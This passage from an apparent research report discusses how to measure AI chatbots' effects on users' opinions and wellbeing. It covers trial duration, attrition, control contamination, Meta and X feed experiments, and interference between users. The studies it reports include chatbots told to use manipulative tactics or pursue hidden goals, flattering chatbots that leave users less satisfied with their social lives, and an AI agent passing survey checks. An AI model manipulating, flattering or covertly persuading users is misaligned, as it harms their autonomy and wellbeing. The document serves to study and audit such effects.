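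Nobody knows how common such agents are. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions, but those were people getting help. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues mainly object that Westwood tested an agent that already had a link to a survey. To contaminate a panel, an agent would also have to open an account, build a credible history and evade the platform's checks on devices and behaviour. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot reproduce the result. They also think a follow-up by Westwood and Frederick probably overstates how much AI help remains after routine quality controls. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction between passing a survey's checks and staying on a panel undetected is sound.

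Participants who get help from another AI are a particular problem in conversation trials, where they have to write most of their side of the exchange. Someone who pastes the chatbot's arguments into another AI and copies back its replies may hardly read either. Developers can reduce the risk by verifying participants' identities, discouraging pasted text and running some sessions on video or in person. They should also report how the result changes when they remove suspicious transcripts, and note that the chatbot itself may affect who looks suspicious.

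### Simulated participants

Some researchers replace people with AI models, which are cheap and cannot come to harm. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with simulated participants. Twelve social scientists tried it and thought it could help researchers understand published procedures and test a design before recruiting anyone, but they stressed that simulated results cannot replace evidence from people. Liu and colleagues also cite research showing that simulated answers change with the model, the invented persona, the wording of the prompt and the order of the answer options.

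Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics in policy conversations with people, then repeated the count with AI models playing the participants. The table shows the share of replies that contained such tactics.

| Instructions to the AI | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation correctly showed which instructions produced more manipulation, but its rates were more than twice as high as those with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Each was told to be either knowledgeable or uninformed, and either compliant or resistant, which is a crude substitute for the variety of real people. This simulation overstated the problem, but another might understate it. The comparison also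 covers only what the AI wrote, so it doesn't show whether simulated participants change their minds as real ones do.

Westwood's agent gives a reason to doubt that simulated participants can replace real ones. Its individual answers were plausible, but as a group its personas fit expected patterns too neatly. For example, none of those under 30 owned a home, while 94.3% of those over 65 did. The agent also never endorsed either of two items on a scale measuring a desire for chaos, which Westwood attributes partly to the model's safety training. A model that does not express destructive impulses is a poor substitute for a person in crisis, so simulations may be least reliable for the people whom researchers can't ethically recruit.

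Adding simulated participants does not solve the problem of sample size either. A million of them would give a very precise estimate of the effect on the simulation, but would not reduce the difference between that effect and the effect on people. Measuring that difference takes real participants. It is safer to have the model predict each real participant's final answer from what they said before the trial, and then adjust for the prediction as researchers do for earlier opinions. If the predictions explain 10% of the variation left after adjusting for earlier opinions, the trial needs about 10% fewer people. If they explain none of it, a large trial loses almost no precision. In both cases, random assignment keeps the model's errors from biasing the estimate.

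## How long effects last

A trial that measures opinions straight after a conversation cannot show whether the effect fades within days or lasts for years, or whether the effects of many conversations add up. A claim about people who use a chatbot every day depends on both.

### How fast one conversation's effect fades

Researchers measure how long an effect lasts by asking participants the same questions again later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this one month after conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first chat and 42% for the second. In 2024, Costello and colleagues had found that conversations arguing against conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by about 20%, with no sign of fading after two months.

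Together, the experiments suggest that part of an effect fades quickly and the rest fades slowly or not at all, although they differed in other ways. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues still found 15% of their effect after five to ten months. If an effect fell to 40% after a month and kept shrinking by the same proportion each month, only about 1% would be left after five months.

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversations and estimated how much of the immediate change in their answers remained. For candidate preference, they estimated that 34% remained, with a 95% interval from 23% to 44%.

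This method does not rely on random assignment, and it can indicate a lasting effect where there was none. Suppose the conversation persuades nobody, and random error accounts for 10% of the variation in people's answers. If two people gave the same answer before the conversation, the one who answers higher afterwards probably has a slightly higher true opinion, and will probably also answer higher a month later. The method's estimate would then be that about 47% of the effect had lasted, even though there was no effect. Lin and colleagues tested the method with simulations, but did not include this kind of error in the first two answers.

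Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids the problem but gives a much less precise result. For candidate preference, the remaining difference was 26% of the original and not statistically significant. For the intention to vote for Harris, the difference was 3.0 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 5.5), almost as large as on the first day, so a developer could not use these data to claim that the effect on votes wears off.

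### How small effects build up

Suppose that each week of use adds e points to a person's opinion, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives to the next week. After t weeks, the total is

e + er + er² + … + er^(t−1) = e(1 − r^t)/(1 − r).

If r is below 1, r^t shrinks towards zero and the total approaches e/(1 − r). If each week adds half a point and r = 0.9, the total approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 points, ten times the effect of a single week. The table shows the total for other values of r, with the same weekly effect.

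| Share surviving each week (r) | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 16.3 | 25 |

The one-week value is the same in every row, so a trial with one session and no follow-up gives no information about r, however many people take part. A four-week trial is not much better at separating the last two rows, which differ by only 0.2 points after four weeks. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, telling those rows apart would take about 200,000 people per arm, even if e were known exactly.

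Longer trials help bound long-run effects, but the bound still depends on r, the share of an effect that remains from one week to the next. In Kalla's eight-week trial of hidden persuasion, the upper bound was about 0.087 standard deviations under the middle assumption. If each week of exposure added the same effect, the long-run bound would be 0.15 standard deviations with r = 0.9 and 0.58 with r = 0.98.

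A developer can estimate r by randomly choosing half of the chatbot group to stop using the chatbot after several weeks, then continuing to compare that half with people who never had it. If the difference is 2 points on the last day of use and 1.8 points a week later, r is about 0.9. Measuring the difference for several more weeks would show whether the fading slows down, which matters because any part of the effect that never fades makes the total grow without limit. If 15% of each half-point were permanent, that part alone would add about 4 points a year.

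A rate estimated from a single conversation may also be wrong for daily use, since repetition can make an opinion last longer. *When LLMs Manipulate* reports that recovery was 28% slower after three or more manipulative interactions. This evidence is weak because the study had 120 participants and its index of how long effects lasted was 0.32 after a week even for neutral messages, which contained no manipulation.

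### Trials that last for weeks

Most of the longer trials study attachment, loneliness and advice-seeking rather than political opinions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 1,996 British adults talked with an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make the model either warmer and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal.

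The weekly effect changed in different directions for different outcomes. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. A one-session trial would have overestimated how much people keep enjoying a warm chatbot and missed their growing attachment to it.

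By the end of the month, the warm versions had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points compared with the cold ones (interval 3.2 to 8.5), with no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. About 23% of participants had come to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will come to want the AI more while liking it less.

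In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one session. A month later, the warm versions' effect on the intention to seek companionship was 1.3 points, which was not significant. This is consistent with the effect needing repeated sessions, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to either one session or a month of sessions.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots used personal information about the participant. After the first day's conversation, people were less willing to follow the personalised chatbots' advice than an ordinary chatbot's, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Willingness then rose over the week in every group, and the gap narrowed. A developer who tested only one session could have concluded that personalisation makes a chatbot less influential.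 Participants also felt closer to the chatbot each day, whether or not it was personalised. Because every participant talked to an AI, the trial cannot show how much of this increase the conversations caused.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal dilemmas or were in a no-AI group. One chatbot flattered users by affirming their views, another stayed neutral and a third challenged them. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.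 These main results compare one chatbot with another, so they measure the effect of flattery, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the best-known of these trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

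People who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Voice users ended up less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a 1–4 scale, after the researchers adjusted for daily minutes of use. But voice made people talk longer, so the adjustment compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which partly undoes the random assignment. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the trial misses any dependence that formed in that week.

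### People who leave the trial

Long trials lose participants, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a chatbot and 1,000 to a control group, and a fifth of each group leaves before answering a final yes-or-no question. Of the 800 who remain in each group, 440 say yes in the chatbot group and 400 in the control group.

Among those who stayed, the effect is 5 percentage points. But the 200 people missing from the chatbot group could all have said no or all have said yes, so the share saying yes in the full group is between 44% and 64%. In the control group, it is between 40% and 60%. The effect on everyone is therefore between −16 percentage points (44 − 60) and 24 percentage points (64 − 40). The width of this range, 40 points, is the sum of the shares missing from the two groups, and recruiting more people does not narrow it.

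The table applies this calculation to the studies above, as if each had a yes-or-no outcome. Where a study gives only an overall figure, the calculation assumes that each group lost the same share.

| Study | Length | Started | Left | Width of worst-case range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues | 5 days | 1,107 | 10% | 20 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1,996 | 9% | 18 |
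| Ibrahim and colleagues, AI groups | 3 weeks | about 1,050 | 16% | 31 |
| Lin and colleagues, follow-up | Over a month | over 2,300 | 16% | 32 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,539 | 61% | 123 |

With no data at all, the range would be 200 points wide, so the OpenAI and MIT trial rules out less than half of it without further assumptions. (Its losses include people whom the researchers excluded for skipping the daily task or using the wrong version.)

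Equal drop-out in both groups is reassuring but does not rule out bias, because a chatbot might drive away people it upsets while the control group loses the same number to boredom. Unequal drop-out is a clearer warning. In the trial of flattering chatbots, 15.7% of people in the AI groups did not finish, compared with 10% in the no-AI group. Part of that gap arises because finishing meant 12 conversations in the AI groups and only two surveys in the no-AI group. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in drop-out, but their test statistic matches a comparison of the three AI groups alone, without the no-AI group.

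The cautious assumption about people who did not return for follow-up depends on what researchers are trying to show. Lin and colleagues wanted to show that persuasion lasts, so they assumed that it had worn off completely in those people, which lowered their estimate from 34% to 25%. The same assumption would favor a developer who wants to show that influence is small. The cautious assumption for that developer is that nothing wore off in the people who did not return, which would raise the estimate to roughly 45%.

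Worst-case ranges are too wide for most purposes, since losing even 1% of each group makes them 2 points wide. Researchers can narrow them by picking some of the missing people at random and trying hard to reach them, with phone calls and larger payments. Suppose 20% of each group is missing and 90% of those selected answer. They can stand in for 90% of all the missing people, which leaves only 2% of each group unaccounted for and narrows the range from 40 points to 4, plus some sampling error.

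### When the control group uses AI too

Over several weeks, researchers cannot easily keep a control group away from AI. According to surveys that Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues cite, around a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults use it daily. If a share c of the control group uses another assistant with the same effect τ as the one on trial, the measured difference is

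(1 − c)τ.

If half the control group uses a similar assistant, the trial measures half the true effect, and if everyone in it does, the trial measures no effect, however strongly the assistants influence people. A result of zero would still support the claim that this assistant has no more influence than its competitors. But it would not measure the effect they share, which could be the larger concern if they all push people in the same direction.

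Researchers can instead pay existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led participants to meet more people in person. Participants had mostly used AI for practical tasks, so a trial restricted to companion chatbots would have missed this effect.

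Two weeks after the break ended, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations. Drop-out makes this later result less certain, because 233 of 306 people in the long-break group answered the follow-up but only 209 of 319 in the other group did. For a yes-or-no outcome, this many missing answers would leave a range of 58 percentage points for the possible difference between the groups.

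A trial that has users take a break from AI also measures only part of the total effect of using it. In the accumulation model with r = 0.9, a user who has built up 5 points of influence still has 81% of it after two weeks without the chatbot. The trial would find a difference of about 1 point, and a developer who took that as the total would underestimate it by a factor of five. Zhao and colleagues also required participants to accept $40 a week to abstain, and the people most attached to their assistant may be the least likely to agree.

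### Judging a changed preference

A change in what people want can be hard to evaluate even when it is measured perfectly. Someone who talks to a warm chatbot for a month and then wants more AI companionship may sincerely say the change was for the better, but the chatbot may have caused both the new preference and their approval of it. Kirk and colleagues similarly suggest that the AI people use now may shape the AI they want later.

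If a chatbot changes what users want, asking whether they are happy with its influence favours the chatbot that influences them most. Judging the change only by their earlier preferences is no better, because by that standard a good teacher who gives a bored student a love of music would have done something wrong. Choices made after a short trial are also a poor guide. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people chose the flattering chatbot after brief conversations with all three chatbots, even though three weeks with it left other participants less satisfied with their social lives.

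If a trial shows that a chatbot barely changes what people want, researchers have little need to decide whether the change was good. If the effect is large, they can collect judgements that the chatbot has not influenced. They could ask participants before the trial which changes in themselves they would welcome or regret. They could also ask the control group to evaluate the changes found in the chatbot group.

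Another test is to tell people afterwards how the chatbot influenced them and see whether they keep the new preference. If many drop it on learning that the chatbot flattered them on purpose, that is good evidence of manipulation. If they keep it, that is weaker evidence that they weren't manipulated, because a preference created by manipulation can remain after people learn about it. For example, someone who has spent a year confiding in a chatbot instead of friends may have few friends left, and so could reasonably still prefer the chatbot.

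## Field experiments on social media platforms

In most of the trials so far, researchers recruited people and then gave them a chatbot. On social media, researchers have altered a live system for people who already used it, sometimes hundreds of thousands at once. They usually alter the feed algorithm, the software that selects and orders the posts a user sees. These experiments are the closest precedent for testing a deployed AI assistant.

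### Facebook's emotion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. Facebook hid some emotionally positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. The users' own posts shifted in the same direction, so people who saw fewer positive posts wrote less positively. The effects were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations.

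Hardly anyone but a platform could have measured effects that small. If the true effect were zero, a trial of this size with users split evenly into two groups could support a bound of about 0.007 standard deviations. Facebook also didn't need to collect any extra data to measure the outcome, because it already had the posts. But words measure feelings imperfectly, since someone may write less cheerfully out of tact when friends seem gloomy. A chatbot company likewise has a record of what its users type, but not of how they vote or what they do with their savings.

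The users did not know about the experiment. PNAS, which published the study, later issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* because of questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since, perhaps because of the criticism. If companies kept experimenting but stopped publishing the results, the public is worse off than before.

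### Three months of altered feeds

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, asked for consent in its next large project. Around the 2020 US presidential election, a team of Meta employees and outside academics changed volunteers' Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months.

*Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes two of the experiments, both led by Andrew Guess of Princeton University. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, the treatment group saw the newest posts first instead of the algorithm's selection. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly. The other experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users saw far less political news and knew less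 about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The loss of knowledge is evidence that the experiment could detect at least some effects on people's minds.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested a third change on 23,377 Facebook users. The experiment moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, which cut those sources' share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. This had no detectable effect on any of eight preregistered measures of attitudes, which included hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. Exposure to like-minded sources fell by 0.77 standard deviations, while seven of the eight estimated effects on attitudes were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

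Nyhan and colleagues also published bounds, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction on every measure. The least precise estimate, for votes and opinions of the candidates, was 0.056, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.12 standard deviations is 6 percentage points. That is modest compared with the effect of a chatbot told to persuade, but it could easily decide an election. The bounds were not part of the preregistered plan, but they are more useful than reporting only "no significant effect".

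Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", according to the magazine Reason. Without a number, a reader can't tell what counts as modest. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) criticises the use of the Meta experiments to rule out moderate or larger effects on society. One reason for caution is that an algorithm may also change what people choose to post, as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out. Everyone, including the control group, then sees the altered posts.

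### Emergency changes during the trial

Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these changes overlapped with the feed experiment and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The control group used Facebook's ordinary algorithm, so its feed changed partway through the trial.

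Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the temporary changes may explain much of the apparent difference between the two feeds.

The trial ran for 91 days, 51 of them from election day onwards. If the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content by 24% on those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the usual algorithm would have shown roughly 32% less such content than the chronological feed, rather than 41% less. The true correction could be smaller or larger, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have masked part of the fall.

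The original team replied that it had made a comparison with the algorithm in use at the time and that its overall conclusions still stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. It agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms from other periods. The team's article had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the emergency changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said that it had been forthcoming.

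The reply is correct but only partly answers the criticism. Random assignment still gave a fair comparison with the feed Facebook was running, but Facebook later withdrew the emergency changes. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which ran on the same dates, both groups had an algorithmic feed, so the changes probably affected both. That result is therefore less open to the criticism, although it still comes from an unusual few months on Facebook.

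A trial supports a claim only about the system as it stood during the trial. Suppose a chatbot moves opinions by 3 points under its usual instructions, but the company introduces more cautious instructions for an election, under which it moves them by 0.5 points. If the cautious version runs for 56% of the trial and the effect on each user is simply the average over time, the trial measures

0.44 × 3 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 1.6 points.

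The chatbot would pass with a limit of 2 points, and the company would then return to a version that exceeds it.

Bagchi and colleagues note that researchers preregister their experiments but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows researchers are studying it could therefore alter its algorithm to improve its image. They do not accuse Meta of doing this. A chatbot developer could avoid this suspicion by keeping the model, its instructions and its filters fixed for everyone in the trial. If a safety problem forces a change, the developer should publish the date and report results separately for the periods before and after it.

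### Experiments on X and YouTube

Real-world experiments on a platform generally require the platform's cooperation, which is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Two teams nevertheless ran experiments on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 American volunteers install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. An AI model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. After three days without any changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for a week in one experiment and added more of them for a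 week in another. Each experiment had its own control group.

Participants who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 0–100 scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder (interval 0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to at least three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. In short surveys inside the feed, anger also changed by about 5 points in the expected directions, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions. About 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so few could have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

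In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off.

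Switching it on moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, the share of users with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose by 7.4 percentage points. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 90% interval from about −0.02 to 0.05, which is narrow enough to be evidence that any effect was small.

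The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the original settings, so people who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently for other reasons, although adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the contrast.

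The YouTube evidence is closer to Meta's results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a purpose-built site that imitated YouTube. The site offered real videos with either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on policy attitudes, though participants used the site too briefly to develop long-term viewing habits.

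### Why some feeds changed attitudes and others did not

The table gives the size of the Facebook and X results in the same unit, without their direction. The figures for the experiments with hostile posts are based on an assumed standard deviation of 25 points for ratings of the other party. The two X teams and Meta classified political posts differently, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

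| Change to the feed | People | Length | Political share of the feed | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | 7% | 0.03 or less on seven of eight measures |
| X: fewer hostile posts | 727 | 1 week | 32% | 0.08 |
| X: more hostile posts | 529 | 1 week | 32% | 0.10 |
| X: algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | about 50% | 0.12 |
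| X: algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | about 50% | 0.02 |

The numbers conflict less than the headlines do, because part of the apparent disagreement is about what to call a small effect. The account of X's algorithm describes an effect of 0.12 as "substantial", while Nyhan and colleagues could only just rule out an effect of that size on all their measures.

Some of the difference between the Facebook and X results is real, and the share of political content probably explains much of it. The average person in the Facebook control group saw 267 posts a day. If 7% were political and just over half of those came from like-minded sources, cutting posts from those sources by a third removed about three political posts a day. Participants also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have offset some of the change. On X, politics filled much more of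 the feed, and Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, while the Facebook experiment reduced all posts from like-minded sources.

What an experiment detects also depends on which outcomes it measures. Switching on X's algorithm changed opinions about the news but had almost no effect on partisanship and hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. A platform that measured only those loyalties would have missed the change in opinions.

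Whether an experiment increases or reduces exposure may matter most for assurance. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources because increasing it raised ethical concerns, and they caution that an increase might have had a larger effect. They also could not measure how years on Facebook had already affected their participants. The asymmetry on X suggests that this gap is serious. If a developer takes an assistant away from existing users and their opinions stay the same, the assistant may still have changed those opinions when the users first adopted it. The developer therefore also needs a trial that gives some new users access later than others. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could have a lasting influence, much as followed accounts do, because early exchanges would shape later ones.

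### Independence by permission

The experiments on X were independent but small. Piccardi and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 points has a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3.8 points, which is too loose for most assurance claims. Gauthier and colleagues had only about 600 people per group for the switch to the algorithm, and relied on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on their assigned feed. Meta's trial of like-minded sources had almost 12,000 people per group and exact records of what each saw, but the company controlled access.

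The terms were good by the standards of industry research. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, according to Princeton SPIA, and it could not block publication. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence.

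Wagner, the independent observer, was more critical. He followed the project for three years, sitting in on some 350 online meetings and conducting 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he calls the research rigorous and trustworthy, but does not recommend the arrangement as a model because it was "independence by permission". He describes several ways in which Meta shaped the work:

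- **Data.** The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it, but they did not have the raw data on individual users.
- **Choice of experiments.** Meta did not let them invent new kinds of feed that might reduce polarization. They could test only changes such as a chronological order.
- **Knowledge of the system.** One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood that it was unavailable. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candour.
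- **Order of publication.** Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. They were also the quickest to analyse.

Preregistration would not have prevented these problems, because a company can still decide which questions anyone can ask. An observer of an AI assistant trial would need access to the record of changes to the system as well as to the researchers' meetings. Wagner attended hundreds of hours of meetings, but the emergency changes became an issue only after publication.

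Companies can also overstate a sound result. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the first papers added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization". *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed that some of his claims went beyond the evidence. The word "alone" also makes the claim very weak, since hardly anyone thinks social media is the only cause of polarization. If the researchers and Meta had agreed beforehand on a sentence stating the outcome, the population and the bound, Meta would have found it harder to claim more.

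Researchers can experiment on some platforms without the company's permission. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), researchers changed volunteers' feeds for eight weeks on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds. They told participants only that the feed might or might not seem different. Access to other platforms has worsened. Bagchi and colleagues report that X and Reddit have become less transparent and that, since 2022, Facebook has not updated the dataset they used. They think laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act could enable independent audits if regulators enforce those laws properly.

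### From feeds to chatbots

No AI company appears to have opened a live assistant to outside experiments on terms like those Meta accepted in 2020. The four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closest, but every participant used the chatbot, and the trial measured loneliness and dependence, not political opinions or financial decisions. Google DeepMind runs its own manipulation experiments. Kalla had to build a chatbot to test hidden persuasion, and Zhao and colleagues paid people to have their assistants blocked.

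Outsiders can build a test chatbot on a company's model, but it will lack the public product's instructions, memory and filters. Browser extensions are less useful to them here than on social media, where an extension can move existing posts up or down. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, and only the company can change how the live product does this.

A developer should not cite the small effects of feeds as evidence that chatbots also have small effects. Political posts in a feed come from many people, compete with family photographs, and do not respond to a reader's objections. A chatbot can keep to one subject and respond to every doubt. This helps explain why a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade moved opinions by more than 9 points, while a week of altered posts on X moved feelings by about 2 points.

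The comparison condition is also less obvious, because no neutral chatbot corresponds to a chronological feed. A company could compare people given its assistant with people given an earlier version, a search engine, or access a few weeks later.

In other respects, an assistant is easier to test than a feed. The company can hold one version fixed for the trial group while everyone else gets updates, and it has a record of every word each participant read. It could also recruit enough people. A bound of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 42,800 people per group, and two such groups together are about an eighth the size of Facebook's emotion experiment.

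Privacy is a harder problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages. Volunteers could agree to share only their survey answers and the dates they used the assistant, which is enough to estimate an average effect. For analyses that require transcripts, outside researchers could write the code and have the company run it, as Meta did. An independent observer could check that the code ran on the complete data.

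## Randomizing groups when influence spreads between people

Even a trial with millions of an assistant's own users can give the wrong answer if those users talk to one another. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that a tax is unfair may repeat the argument over dinner to a member of the control group.

### What an ordinary trial assumes

The difference between the two groups in a trial equals the effect of giving everyone the chatbot only if nobody's outcome depends on anyone else's assignment. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) explain it with two parallel universes, one in which everyone has a new product and one in which nobody does. A trial can sample both universes at once when users hardly affect one another, as when a search engine tests a new colour scheme. If users do influence one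 another, neither group behaves as it would in the universe it represents.

With interference, a person's outcome depends on the whole list of assignments, Z, and not only on their own. The average treatment effect for N people is then

(1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(everyone exposed) − Yᵢ(no one exposed)].

Nobody can observe both terms, because a population cannot be fully exposed and fully unexposed at the same time.

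Chatbots break the assumption in several ways. Users repeat what a chatbot told them, and they paste its text into messages and posts that other people read. They also have relatives and colleagues who use the same system, so they may hear the same argument from several people who seem to have reached it independently. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) analyses how companies compare AI models by random assignment. Li assumes that different users' conversations are independent, but acknowledges that this fails if users learn from each other or if the model's replies to one user depend on its conversations with others.

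Suppose a company gives a chatbot to a random half of a town. Compared with a town that has no chatbot, the exposed half moves by 4 points and their friends in the control group move by 3. The trial's estimated effect is 4 − 3 = 1 point. With a standard error of 0.35, the upper confidence bound is 1.6 points, so the chatbot would pass a limit of 2 points even though it moved both groups by at least 3.

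The effect of a full launch could be larger still. If friends' influence grows in proportion to the share s of them who use the chatbot, a user moves by β + γs and a non-user by γs. In the example, half of each person's friends use the chatbot, so γ/2 = 3 and β = 1. If everyone used it, the effect would be β + γ = 7 points.

Recruiting strangers from all over the country prevents participants from influencing one another, but the trial would still measure an effect of 1 point, because hardly any of their friends would be using the chatbot. That is the correct effect of one person's use in isolation, but it leaves out the other 6 points.

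### How far influence can travel

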